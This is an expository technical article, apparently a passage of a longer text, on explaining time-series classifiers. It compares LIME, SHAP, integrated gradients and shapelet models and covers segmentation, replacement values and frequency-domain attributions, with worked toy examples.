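# Explaining time-series classifiers: LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and shapelet models compared

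## Time-series classifiers and the kinds of explanation

A time series is an ordered sequence of measurements, such as the voltage of a heartbeat sampled at regular intervals or the position of a hand in successive frames of a film. Time-series classification assigns a whole sequence to a class, for example labelling a heartbeat as normal or as an infarction, or a movement as walking or running. Computers learn to do this from labelled examples, and most of the programs that do it well are hard to follow. A neural network may carry out millions of multiplications before it returns a probability, and the probability alone doesn't show which stretch of the series produced it.

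Explanation methods are meant to supply that account. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and integrated gradients all start from an already trained classifier. They give each part of the series an attribution, a number for how much that part contributed to the output. The attributions of all time points, drawn as colours along the series, form a saliency map. Shapelet models instead classify a series by looking for short patterns, called shapelets, so the patterns that decide the class also serve as the explanation.

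### Series, channels and classifiers

Write T for the number of time steps and D for the number of quantities measured at each step. Each of these quantities is a channel. A series is then a table of T × D numbers, univariate if D = 1 and multivariate if D is larger. A classifier for K classes is a function

f : ℝ^(T×D) → [0, 1]^K

that takes the table and returns K probabilities adding up to 1, which is in substance the definition that Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, use in their review of the field.

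One example is GunPoint, a small dataset that appears in over a thousand papers. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, describe how two actors were filmed aiming at a target with either a replica gun or a bare hand. The series is the horizontal position of the hand in each frame. GunPoint has T = 150, D = 1 and K = 2, and a classifier might return 0.92 for "gun" and 0.08 for "point". BasicMotions, which holds smartwatch recordings of people resting, walking, running and playing badminton, has T = 100, D = 6 and K = 4, so a classifier takes 600 numbers and returns four. An explanation normally concerns only one output, most often the probability of the predicted class.

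Research on explanation often deals with three kinds of neural network. Convolutional networks slide short lists of learned weights, called kernels, along the series and compute a weighted sum of neighbouring points at every position. Further layers do the same to the results. Recurrent networks process the series one step at a time, carrying forward a summary of the past. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates that control what stays in that summary. Transformers compute how much weight to give each of the other time steps when processing a given step, then combine the steps using those weights. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, point out that a plain transformer does not account for order, so designers have to add information about each point's position.

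The ROCKET family also uses kernels but does not learn them. The method in *ROCKET* (2019) draws kernels at random and trains only a linear classifier on their responses. By default it uses 10,000 kernels and, according to *MINIROCKET* (2020), computes two numbers from each: the largest response anywhere in the series and the proportion of responses above zero. For example, if the series is (0, 0, 3, 3, 0) and a toy kernel (−1, 1) subtracts each point from the next, the responses are 0, 3, 0 and −3, so the two numbers are 3 and 1/4. Ten thousand kernels therefore yield 20,000 features. According to *HYDRA* (2022), the later variant MiniRocket removes nearly all the randomness, and MultiRocket adds three more ways of summarising the responses and also transforms the differences between successive points.

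These methods matter here because neural networks do not dominate time-series classification as they do image recognition. According to *RocketPFN* (2026), the strongest published method on the standard datasets is still HIVE-COTE 2.0, a 2021 combination of four classifiers built on shapelets, symbolic words, intervals and random kernels. RocketPFN feeds random-kernel features to a pretrained model for tabular data and matches HIVE-COTE 2.0's mean accuracy of 0.900 on 92 datasets. Large networks pretrained on time series and used unchanged as feature extractors do not yet match HIVE-COTE 2.0 or the random-kernel family. An explanation method that works only on neural networks therefore cannot be applied to some of the classifiers people would most want explained.

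The standard datasets come from two archives. The UCR archive, from the University of California, Riverside, opened in 2002 with 16 univariate datasets and has held 128 since 2018. The UEA archive, from the University of East Anglia, opened in 2018 with 30 multivariate datasets. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues have since expanded it to 133 problems under the name Multiverse, described in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026). Its series have 8 to 17,984 time points and 2 to 1,345 channels, and more than three quarters of the problems concern motion or biological signals. Such datasets give each series one label but don't mark which part of the series justifies it. Theissler and colleagues regret this because it leaves nothing to check an explanation against.

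### Three distinctions

A **post-hoc** explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a finished classifier. If a hospital has trained a convolutional network on heartbeats, an analyst can run LIME on it afterwards without changing its weights. An **intrinsic** explanation consists of quantities that the classifier itself uses to decide. For example, a decision tree may send a heartbeat left or right according to its distance from a stored pattern, and that pattern and distance are the explanation. Other authors call intrinsic explanations "ante-hoc", and *ShapeX* (2025) uses "in-hoc".

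A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the classifier because a separate procedure produces it. Intrinsic explanations avoid this risk, but they are not always easy to understand. Theissler and colleagues doubt that time series have a true counterpart to the small decision trees people can read for tabular data, because a tree for series first needs features or shapelets, and that step needs explaining too. ROCKET's final stage is a linear model whose weights anyone can print, but they are hard to interpret because there are 20,000 of them, attached to the responses of random kernels.

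A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global one describes how the classifier behaves over a whole class or dataset. Class activation mapping, which colours a series by how strongly each stretch drove a convolutional network towards a class, can provide both. The map of a single heartbeat is a local explanation. Mekonnen, in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies*, cites work that produces a global one by averaging the maps of all training series in a class. The average is useful only if the series line up. If the pattern that identifies the class starts at point 20 in one series and point 70 in another, averaging blurs it. Most research on time series has focused on local explanations, and there are still few global methods, as *L2GTX* (2026) notes.

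A **model-agnostic** method only needs to send inputs to the classifier and collect the outputs, while a **model-specific** method works only with certain classifiers. Suppose the hospital bought its heartbeat classifier as sealed software that returns only probabilities. LIME would still work, but Grad-CAM, a relative of class activation mapping, would not, because it needs gradients from inside a convolutional network. (A gradient is how fast the output changes as an input or internal quantity changes slightly.) Theissler and colleagues consider agnostic methods especially valuable for time series because very different kinds of classifier compete there, and only an agnostic method can explain them all in the same terms. They also count every intrinsic explanation as model-specific, since it can explain only the classifier it belongs to.

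### What an explanation points to

In the same review, Theissler and colleagues group explanation methods by what the methods show the user. For a GunPoint recording that the classifier labelled "gun", an explanation based on time points could be a list of 150 scores, one for each frame. One based on subsequences could identify a short pattern in the recording, such as a dip of the hand near the holster. One based on instances could show a complete second recording for comparison. A residual group holds other kinds of explanation, such as formulas in temporal logic.

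The review defines an explanation based on time points as one that scores every point in every channel, so a BasicMotions series needs 600 scores. Subsequences can be "proper", meaning continuous stretches of the series itself, or "improper", meaning patterns that need not occur exactly in any series. The review counts shapelets as improper because a classifier measures how close a series comes to a shapelet and rarely finds a perfect match. Instance-based explanations use a whole series, real or synthetic, or statistics computed over a whole series. In the literature the review covers, time-point explanations are mostly local, while subsequence and instance-based explanations are more often global.

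These kinds of explanation overlap. LEFTIST, a method covered in the same survey, cuts a series into equal segments and runs LIME or SHAP on them. This gives each segment a score, and assigning that score to every point in the segment also produces a saliency map. Theissler and colleagues place LEFTIST between time points and subsequences. According to *CoLaX* (2026), as models have grown, research has moved away from scores for single points and towards subsequences.

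The four methods fall into place as follows.

| Method | Post-hoc or intrinsic | Local or global | What it needs from the classifier | What it points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Post-hoc | Local | Inputs and outputs | Time points or segments |
| SHAP | Post-hoc | Local | Inputs and outputs, or internals, depending on the variant | Time points or segments |
| Integrated gradients | Post-hoc | Local | Gradients of the output | Time points |
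| Shapelet models | Intrinsic | Both: patterns for the class, distances for one series | Nothing further; the explanation is part of the classifier | Subsequences |

Two cells in the column on access often cause confusion. One is for integrated gradients, which is post-hoc but not model-agnostic in the strict sense. The method adds up gradients between a reference series and the observed one, so it needs a classifier that has useful gradients. Take a one-point classifier that returns 0.1 for values below 2 and 0.9 from 2 upwards, with a reference value of 0 and an observed value of 3. The output rises by 0.8, but the attribution is 0 because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Decision trees behave like this, and HIVE-COTE 2.0 contains many of them. Half of ROCKET's feature set does too, because a proportion of positive responses changes in steps. Integrated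 gradients is easy to mistake for a model-agnostic method because *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents it as requiring no change to the network, only some calls to the standard gradient operation. The paper also proves that the method satisfies implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs get identical attributions, even if they are built differently.

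SHAP is a family of methods. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines one target quantity, based on the Shapley values of game theory, and describes six ways to approximate it. Shapley sampling values and Kernel SHAP are model-agnostic. Linear SHAP, Low-Order SHAP, Max SHAP and Deep SHAP exploit the structure of particular models; Deep SHAP, for example, passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network. The variants differ in their assumptions and in how much access to the model they need, so readers can't tell which approximation produced a result reported only as "SHAP".

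### Other explanations a reader will meet

Class activation mapping applies to convolutional networks that end in global average pooling, a layer that replaces each filter's responses with their mean over time. The network multiplies each mean by a class weight and adds up the products. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) explains that the map applies the same weights to the filters' responses before they are averaged. If two filters respond with (0, 4, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and their weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the map is (−0.2, 1.8, −0.2), which is highest at the middle time point. Grad-CAM computes the weights from gradients, so the network doesn't have to end in global average pooling.

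Many authors class attention weights, the numbers a transformer uses to mix time steps, as an intrinsic explanation. *T-MoXAI* (2026) acknowledges that their faithfulness is disputed. Theissler and colleagues give the main reason for doubt, which is that quite different weights can lead to the same output, so a high weight does not prove that the time step mattered.

Learned masks are sets of numbers, usually one per time point and channel, that control how much of the original value is kept. An optimiser adjusts the mask until it identifies the points the prediction depends on. Dynamask fits a separate mask to each series. TimeX trains a second network to produce masks for any series and to behave much like the original classifier. PERT, which the 2022 review covers, takes replacement values from other series in the dataset and learns how far it can alter each time step without changing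 the prediction.

Prototypes are typical series that each stand for many members of a class. They give a quick sense of what the classifier treats as typical of a class, but do not mark which part of the series is decisive. Counterfactuals show a small change that would have altered the result. *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) describes a counterfactual method called Native Guide. Given a heartbeat classified as normal, it finds the most similar training heartbeat from the infarction class. It copies the most influential stretch of that heartbeat into the original and lengthens the stretch until the classification changes. A cardiologist then sees the patient's own curve alongside a version that the classifier would label an infarction.

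### Why a series is harder to read than an image

If a classifier labels a photograph "rooster" and the explanation highlights the comb, anyone can see that this makes sense. Theissler and colleagues, who give this example, add that a time series often means nothing to a viewer who doesn't know the field it comes from. Rojat and colleagues observe that people take in a photo or a text at once and hear sounds without effort, but are not used to seeing a sound, or anything else that unfolds in time, as a line on a graph. Many UCR series have also been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the vertical axis no longer shows units such as volts or centimetres.

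Neighbouring points also carry much the same information. On the smooth stretch 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, a linear classifier that uses only the middle point, with weight 1, computes 2.1, and so does one that ignores the middle point and gives the outer points a weight of 0.5 each. The two will agree closely on any smooth series, but a faithful explanation of the first would highlight only the middle point, and a faithful explanation of the second only the outer points. Neither explanation would look wrong. Pixels in a photograph are correlated too, but the viewer can see the object they belong to and judge the highlighted area as a whole. LIME and SHAP add to the difficulty when they treat each time step as an independent feature, a practice that Mekonnen criticises.

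The order of the values also matters. The series (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1, 0) contain the same values, but one rises and the other falls. Two classes may differ in a slope or a delay, which involves several points together, while a saliency map can only colour individual points. In the Freezer data that Dau and colleagues describe, one class is the power demand of a fridge freezer in a kitchen and the other is that of a freezer in the garage of the same house. Both curves jump when the compressor starts, sink slowly and drop back. The classes differ in how fast the demand sinks just after the fiftieth point, which is hard to notice even for someone who knows where to look. A map that coloured those points would be correct, but it would not show whether the level, the slope or a small kink was responsible.

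Expert knowledge is of limited help in judging explanations. Theissler and colleagues describe a study in which two medical doctors examined the parts of heartbeat recordings that an attention-based classifier had marked as important. The doctors found no medical significance in them, because the marks did not cover entire intervals, the units in which doctors read a heartbeat. On a second dataset, they accepted about half of the explanations. Two doctors are a small sample, and their judgment cannot show whether an explanation was poor or whether it accurately described a classifier that relied on something doctors do not use.

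## Dividing a series into parts and removing them

LIME and SHAP both work out what a part of the input contributes by comparing the classifier's outputs with and without that part. Most time-series classifiers, however, accept neither gaps nor series of a different length, so nobody can simply cut a stretch out. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), in *timeXplain*, therefore treat removal as replacement. Their procedure divides a series x into parts and uses a list z of ones and zeros to record which parts to keep. If time step t belongs to part k(t), the altered series is

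h(z)ₜ = xₜ if z has a 1 for part k(t), and rₜ otherwise,

where r is a second series of the same length that supplies the reference values. Take x = (4, 4, 8, 4, 4, 4), cut into three parts of two points, and let r consist of zeros. Then z = (1, 0, 1) gives (4, 4, 0, 0, 4, 4), and z = (1, 1, 1) gives back x itself. The analyst has to decide where to cut and what to put in r before either method can start, and both decisions affect the attributions.

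### Why single time points make poor parts

The obvious division treats every time point as a separate part, but removing a single point can then have little effect if its neighbours carry much of the same information. Suppose a classifier averages five neighbouring points and returns "high" if the average is above 1. If all five points equal 2, replacing any one of them with 0 lowers the average only to 1.6, and the label stays the same. Each point looks irrelevant, although the five together determine the label.

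Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023), in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*, illustrate the same problem using a classifier that returns 1 only if all three of its input values are 1. If the input is (0, 0, 1), changing only the first value or only the second leaves the output at 0, but changing both makes it 1. Grouping neighbouring points helps with redundancy within a stretch of the series. To detect dependence between distant stretches, a method has to remove several parts at once, as LIME and SHAP do.

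Replacing a point can also create a spike. On the smooth stretch 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, a kernel that subtracts each point from the next outputs 0.1 and 0.1. Replacing the middle point with 0 changes these outputs to −2.0 and 2.2. If the classifier's output then changes, the likely cause is the spike rather than the loss of the value 2.1.

Dividing a series into segments also reduces the number of possible combinations of kept and replaced parts. A GunPoint recording has 150 points, which allow 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵, while ten segments allow 1,024. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) reports that explaining segments instead of points has cut the computation for SHAP by a few orders of magnitude.

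Explaining a series by its segments assumes that points in the same segment affect the output in similar ways, an assumption Mujkanovic and colleagues call temporal coherence. If one point raises the output by 0.3 and another in the same segment lowers it by 0.3, removing the segment may leave the output unchanged, and the explanation would then miss both effects.

### Where to cut

The simplest way to divide a series is into segments of equal length. A GunPoint recording divided into four has 37 or 38 points in each segment. The cuts ignore the shape of the curve, so they can split a pattern or combine two different ones. For example, dividing the series (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5) into three gives (1, 1), (1, 5) and (5, 5), and the middle segment contains the only jump. Images are easier to divide because explanation methods can use superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that usually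 match something a person recognises. *TS-MULE* (2021), which adapts LIME to forecasting, notes that time series are hard to segment in this way without knowledge of the field they come from.

Change-point detection places the cuts where the series starts to behave differently. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, use a version that charges each segment for its departures from its own mean. A segment from step i to step j costs

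cost(i, j) = Σ (xₜ − m)², with t running from i to j,

where m is the mean of that segment. To divide (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5) into two, a cut after the third point costs 0. A cut after the second leaves the segment (1, 5, 5, 5), which has a mean of 4 and costs 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. Dynamic programming, which builds the best division of a long series from the best divisions of its beginnings, finds the cheapest set of cuts without trying them all.

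Other procedures take shortcuts or use a different criterion. The list below follows the descriptions by Papadeas and colleagues, who compared eight segmentation methods and found it hard to improve on segments of equal length.

- Binary segmentation makes the single best cut, then repeats the search inside each of the two pieces.
- Bottom-up segmentation starts with many short pieces and keeps merging neighbours until it reaches the desired number.
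- Greedy Gaussian segmentation treats each segment as a sample from a normal distribution and looks for cuts that make the data most probable.
- Information gain segmentation chooses each cut to reduce entropy, a measure of disorder, as much as possible.
- Kernel change-point detection first transforms the data, then looks for shifts in the mean of the transformed values.
- ClaSP trains a small classifier at every possible cut to tell the subsequences on the left from those on the right, and it cuts where the scores peak.

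*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022), which adapts LIME to time series, introduced nearest-neighbour segmentation. The procedure divides the series into short windows and finds the most similar other windows for each. It marks a boundary where two adjacent windows have different nearest neighbours. Because it compares windows by shape, it can separate two patterns with the same average level, which the squared-error cost above would miss. Like ClaSP, it handles one channel at a time, so the boundaries in a multivariate series may differ between channels.

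None of these procedures consults the classifier. A boundary can be perfectly sensible for the data and still cut through the one kink that the classifier relies on. Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InteDisUX*, let the classifier's response guide the segmentation. They begin with many short segments of equal length and score each one by adding up the integrated gradients of its points. In every round the algorithm considers merging each pair of neighbours and computes two quantities:

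- The discrimination gain is the increase in the average distance between consecutive segments. A merge scores well if the segments that remain differ more from their neighbours.
- The faithfulness gain comes from reversing the top-ranked segment in time and recording how far the probability of the correct class falls. A merge scores well if the fall becomes larger.

The algorithm makes the merge with the highest discrimination gain, provided neither gain is negative, and stops when no merge qualifies. The number of segments can therefore vary between series, whereas LIMESegment always used three in this comparison. Three segments with fixed replacement values allow only eight different altered series, so a sample of a hundred consists mostly of duplicates.

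InteDisUX had a higher average faithfulness score across five kinds of neural network than LIMESegment on all 12 datasets tested, for instance 0.738 against 0.364 on Strawberry. But InteDisUX also uses this score to guide its merging of segments, so an advantage was to be expected. When Tran and colleagues switched off the faithfulness criterion, their method was ahead on 8 of the 12 datasets. Unlike LIME, InteDisUX needs gradients, so it doesn't work with every kind of model.

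### What to put in the gap

A small example helps compare the options for replacement values. The training data consist of two series, (4, 4, 8, 4, 4, 4) from the class "early peak" and (6, 6, 6, 10, 6, 6) from the class "late peak". The task is to remove the middle two points of the first series.

| Source of the replacement values | Resulting series | How it departs from the training data |
|---|---|---|
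| Zeros | 4, 4, 0, 0, 4, 4 | A trough, although no training value is below 4 |
| Mean of the series | 4, 4, 4.7, 4.7, 4, 4 | A low shelf and no peak |
| Mean of the segment | 4, 4, 6, 6, 4, 4 | A peak with a flat top |
| Training average at each time step | 4, 4, 7, 7, 4, 4 | A flat top made from two sharp peaks |
| Normal noise, one possible draw | 4, 4, 3.8, 7.5, 4, 4 | A dip before the peak |
| The series from the other class | 4, 4, 6, 10, 4, 4 | A peak 6 above its surroundings, where real ones rise by 4 |
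| Generative model, one possible draw | 4, 4, 4, 8, 4, 4 | Possibly not at all, if the model is good |

Every row except the last contains an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything the classifier was trained on. Training shapes a classifier's output only for series like those in the training data. For other inputs the output may be arbitrary, and an attribution computed from it may poorly reflect how the classifier handles real series. Meng and colleagues point out that this problem had received much less attention for time series than for images. A flat stretch in a curve can be harder to recognise as abnormal than a grey square in a photograph.

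The choice of replacement value alone can change which segments seem important. A classifier that reports a fault whenever two neighbouring points differ by more than 5 labels the constant series (6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6) as normal. Replacing any segment with zeros creates a jump of 6 and changes the label to "fault", so every segment seems essential to the normal label. Replacing a segment with the mean of the series changes nothing, so no segment seems to matter.

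Zeros are nonetheless a common default. When each series is rescaled to a mean of 0, as in many UCR archive datasets, zero equals both the mean of the series and the mean of all training values. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) explains why zero doesn't represent the absence of a signal in such data. Suppose an appliance draws (0, 0, 6, 0) units of power. Rescaling to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives about (−0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58), so zero now represents a draw of 1.5 units. Replacing the quiet stretches with zeros makes the appliance appear to draw power during them, and the explanation may attribute to those stretches an effect that the replacement caused.

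An average computed separately for each time step avoids the largest jumps because it follows the usual course of the data. But it blurs together patterns that don't line up, as averaged saliency maps do. This blurring produced the flat top in the table.

Noise is meant to destroy a pattern without adding another one. Mujkanovic and colleagues draw it from a normal distribution whose mean and variance come either from the same time step across the training series or from all values together. This keeps the values in a plausible range, but each is drawn independently. Successive measurements of a moving hand are nearly equal, so a noisy segment is far more jagged than the data around it.

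*timeXplain* also offers a randomly chosen real series as the source of replacement values, because real data have a realistic texture. The join can still be wrong, as in the table, where a peak from a series at level 6 sits in a series at level 4. When the values come from one series, the attributions describe what separates x from that series, and they may omit parts that the two share but that the classifier needs. If the chosen series resembles x, hardly any part will seem to matter. Mujkanovic and colleagues reduce the role of chance by averaging over several randomly chosen series. Some deletion tests take their replacement values from the average of an opposing class, which deliberately contrasts x with that class but also blurs the values.

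A generative model, the remedy that Meng and colleagues propose, learns what normally occurs in a gap given the rest of the series. If x₋ᵣ is the series without part r, the output with that part missing is

p(c | x₋ᵣ) = E[ p(c | x*ᵣ, x₋ᵣ) ],

where p(c | …) is the classifier's probability for class c and E is the average over fillings x*ᵣ that are plausible given x₋ᵣ. If the classifier gives 0.9 for the intact series, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for three plausible fillings, the output without the part is 0.5 and the part accounts for a drop of 0.4. Nobody knows the true distribution of fillings, so the result is only as good as the generative model.

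Even a perfect generative model can hide a point's importance, because it predicts the removed value from its neighbours. If the neighbours are 2.0 and 2.2, it will fill in something close to 2.1. A classifier that uses only the middle point will then return nearly the same output as before, so that point will receive an attribution near zero. Unrealistic values can reveal the dependence because they break the link between neighbours, but they may also produce meaningless outputs. No choice of replacement avoids both problems, so an explanation should always come with its reference values.

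### When the class depends on a frequency

The discussion so far has assumed that the evidence is located at particular times, which may not be true of a hum, a vibration or a rhythm. Suppose a classifier measures how strongly a four-point series alternates, using |x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄| / 4. For (3, 1, 3, 1) it returns 1. Replacing any single point with the mean, 2, lowers the output to 0.75, so all four points receive the same attribution and the saliency map is a uniform colour. The map is faithful, since the classifier uses all four points equally, but it doesn't show that the classifier responds to alternation.

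Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, tested whether common methods can reveal latent properties, which shape the whole series without appearing at any one point. They applied LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and the related DeepLIFT to simulated data and concluded that none could highlight these properties. An extended study, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), included ten experiments. In four, the class depended on a short pattern at the start, in the middle, at the end or at a random position. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the sine waves that made up the series.

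The extended study again found that the maps were not interpretable when the class depended on a latent property. Poor classification can't fully explain this, because a convolutional network classified about 96% of the series correctly in the frequency and phase experiments and 99.8% in the amplitude experiments. An LSTM classified only 52% correctly in the phase experiments, so a map of its decisions could show little. The simulated series consist of sine waves plus noise, which makes the latent property unusually clean, though the study also includes real recordings from machine bearings. The study recommends trying counterfactuals when a map is unreadable. In the amplitude and phase experiments, Native Guide's counterfactuals showed how the peaks differed.

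### Frequencies and symbols as parts

A more direct solution is to change what counts as a part. The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its inverse turns the waves back into a series. Rezaei and Liu use this to explain an existing classifier without retraining it. Let M be the classifier, F the transform and z = F(x) the transformed series. They place the inverse transform in front of the classifier and treat the two as one:

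M′(z) = M(F⁻¹(z)).

Since F⁻¹(F(x)) = x, the new classifier returns the same output as the old one. But its inputs are now frequencies, so LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients will attribute its output to frequencies. In the example above, (3, 1, 3, 1) consists of a constant 2 and an alternation of size 1. Removing the alternation leaves (2, 2, 2, 2) and lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a single part now accounts for the entire effect.

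The same device works with any transform that can be undone, although methods based on gradients also need the inverse to be smooth almost everywhere. Rezaei and Liu describe four besides the plain Fourier transform:

- A short-time Fourier transform shows which frequencies occur when.
- Differencing replaces each value with its change from the one before. A flat stretch becomes a row of zeros, so for a movement or a heartbeat a zero really does mean that nothing happens.
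- The "min zero" transform shifts the series so that its lowest value is 0 and stores the original minimum as an extra number. This suits appliances that are off most of the time. The extra number moves the whole series when it changes, so most methods give it a huge attribution, and Rezaei and Liu leave it out.
- Decomposition splits the series into components such as a trend and a cycle, and the inverse adds them up again.

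These parts are less independent than they look. Keeping the first value and differencing the rest turns the series (2, 2, 5, 5) into (2, 0, 3, 0). Setting the 3 to 0 and reversing the transform gives (2, 2, 2, 2), so changing one difference alters that point and every later one.

*timeXplain* divides a series into frequency bands, which are narrow at low frequencies, where series usually carry most information, and wider at high frequencies. It can filter out a band or replace it with one from another series. Mujkanovic and colleagues also define a version with only two parts, the mean and the standard deviation of the whole series, for classifiers that may depend on overall level or spread. SoundLIME, a similar method for audio, divides a recording by time, frequency or both, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). *Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends integrated gradients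 to other domains, for instance to recordings in which every time point mixes a heart signal with interference.

Wavelets keep some information about both time and frequency. *MIX* (Tran, Doan and colleagues, 2025) uses the Haar wavelet, which replaces each pair of values with their average and half their difference, apart from a scaling factor. The series (3, 1, 5, 5) becomes the averages (2, 5) and the half-differences (1, 0). Repeating the step on the averages gives 3.5 and −1.5. The 1 describes the quick drop from 3 to 1, and the −1.5 describes the slower rise from the first half of the series to the second. *MIX* computes explanations at several resolutions and uses the results from one to refine the others.

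Rezaei and Liu tested nine explanation methods by setting to zero every part with a non-negligible attribution and counting how often the predicted class changed. On FordA, a dataset of engine noise, zeroing the parts identified by integrated gradients changed the predictions of a residual network (a deep convolutional network) for 51% of the series when the parts were time points and 98% when they were frequencies. The figures were 51% and 63% for Kernel SHAP, and 6% and 14% for LIME. On ElectricDevices, where appliances switch on and off at particular times, integrated gradients did just as well with time points (100%) as with frequencies (98%).

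These numbers make frequencies look somewhat more important than they are. Zeroing one strong frequency alters the whole series, which *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) gives as a reason for large changes in output. Methods that measure from a reference value also tend to favour high-amplitude frequencies, because those lie furthest from zero. The 51% may show little about explanation quality. FordA has two classes, so if series full of zeros always receive the same label, about half the predictions will change whatever the explanation highlighted.

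Frequencies aren't always better than time points, either. A single spike such as (4, 0, 0, 0) contains all frequencies in equal strength, so its frequency map is as uniform as the time map of the alternation was. Under the uncertainty principle, a signal confined to a few moments must spread over many frequencies, and vice versa. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* uses this principle to check whether the time map and the frequency map of one prediction could describe the same feature. If both are concentrated on a few parts, they can't. The classifier may then be using both a short pattern and a dominant frequency, and either map alone would miss one of them.

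A series can also be converted into symbols. SAX, an established technique, averages the values in each of several equal segments and converts each average into a letter. With three letters and rescaled data, the boundaries lie at about −0.43 and 0.43, so the averages −0.9, 0.1 and 1.2 become a, b and c. *EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares SAX with two neural networks that learn their own alphabets, in which each symbol represents 25 time steps. An attribution to a symbol therefore corresponds to a stretch of the original series.

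EXCODER trains a new classifier directly on the symbols instead of attaching an inverse transform to an existing one, so its explanations can't account for a classifier already in use. The advantage is that the new classifier can be trained to handle missing parts. Hahn and colleagues add an "unknown" symbol to the learned alphabets and, during training, substitute it for other symbols with a probability of 0.10 or 0.15. However, this training doesn't cover every combination of replacements. For series of eight symbols and a probability of 0.15, only about 2% of training series would have half or more of their symbols replaced, while LIME and SHAP routinely remove that many.

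Hahn and colleagues measured how much more a classifier's performance fell when they removed the highest-ranked parts of a series than when they removed random ones. The difference was largest for a classifier that used learned symbols on data from milling machines, but for classifiers that used the raw values on heartbeat and welding data.

### A toy classifier

The next three sections apply LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients to the same small case, so that any difference in the results comes from the methods. A series has three segments, A, B and C. The letters a, b and c equal 1 if the segment keeps its original values and 0 if reference values replace them. The classifier's probability for the predicted class is

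f(a, b, c) = 0.10 + 0.40b + 0.40bc.

In a hypothetical machine recording, segment B contains a knock and segment C contains an echo that the classifier counts as evidence only after a knock. The classifier uses nothing in segment A. The eight possible outputs are as follows.

| A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
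| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

The intact series scores 0.90 and the fully replaced one 0.10, so there is a difference of 0.80 to explain. Segment A should clearly receive none of it, but the shares of B and C are open to dispute. Removing one segment at a time from the intact series lowers the score by 0.80 for B and 0.40 for C, a total of 1.20, which is more than the difference. Restoring one segment at a time to the fully replaced series raises the score by 0.40 for B and nothing for C, which is less than the difference. Neither total matches because the term 0.40bc belongs to B and C jointly, and each method needs a rule for dividing it.

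## How LIME fits a simple model around one series

LIME queries the classifier on many altered copies of one series, then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's outputs from which segments each copy keeps. Each segment's coefficient is its attribution. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method with examples from text and images, where the parts are words or superpixels. By January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited it, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a 2025 survey of LIME and its variants.

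### The procedure

For a time series, the steps are as follows.

1. Divide the series x into d segments and choose reference values.
2. Draw a random mask z, a list of d ones and zeros. Ribeiro and colleagues first draw how many segments to keep and then which ones.
3. Build the altered series h(z) and record f(h(z)), the classifier's probability for the class in question.
4. Give this sample a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the altered series is to x.
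5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N samples, then fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d to them.
6. Read each coefficient w_k as the attribution of segment k. A positive one means that keeping the segment raises the probability.

The linear model g is known as the surrogate, because it stands in for the classifier in the neighbourhood of x. LIME chooses the surrogate that minimises

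L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) [f(h(z)) − g(z)]²,

where the sum runs over all samples. L is the weighted squared error, so a mistake on a nearby sample costs more than the same mistake on a distant one. The weight comes from an exponential kernel,

π(z) = exp(−dist(z)² / σ²),

where dist(z) is the distance between the altered series and x, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off. Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate with more than a chosen number of non-zero coefficients, so that the explanation stays short. Since they can't minimise this expression directly, they first run Lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. They then refit the surviving coefficients by ordinary weighted least squares.

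Most of the computing time goes into querying the classifier. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than 3 seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees on a laptop, but about 10 minutes for a large image network.

### The toy classifier

In the three-segment example, let each removed segment halve the weight. The intact series then has weight 1, a series with one segment removed has 1/2, and the fully replaced series has 1/8. This is the exponential kernel with σ ≈ 1.20, if the squared distance is the number of removed segments. With each of the eight masks used once and no limit on the number of coefficients, the weighted fit is

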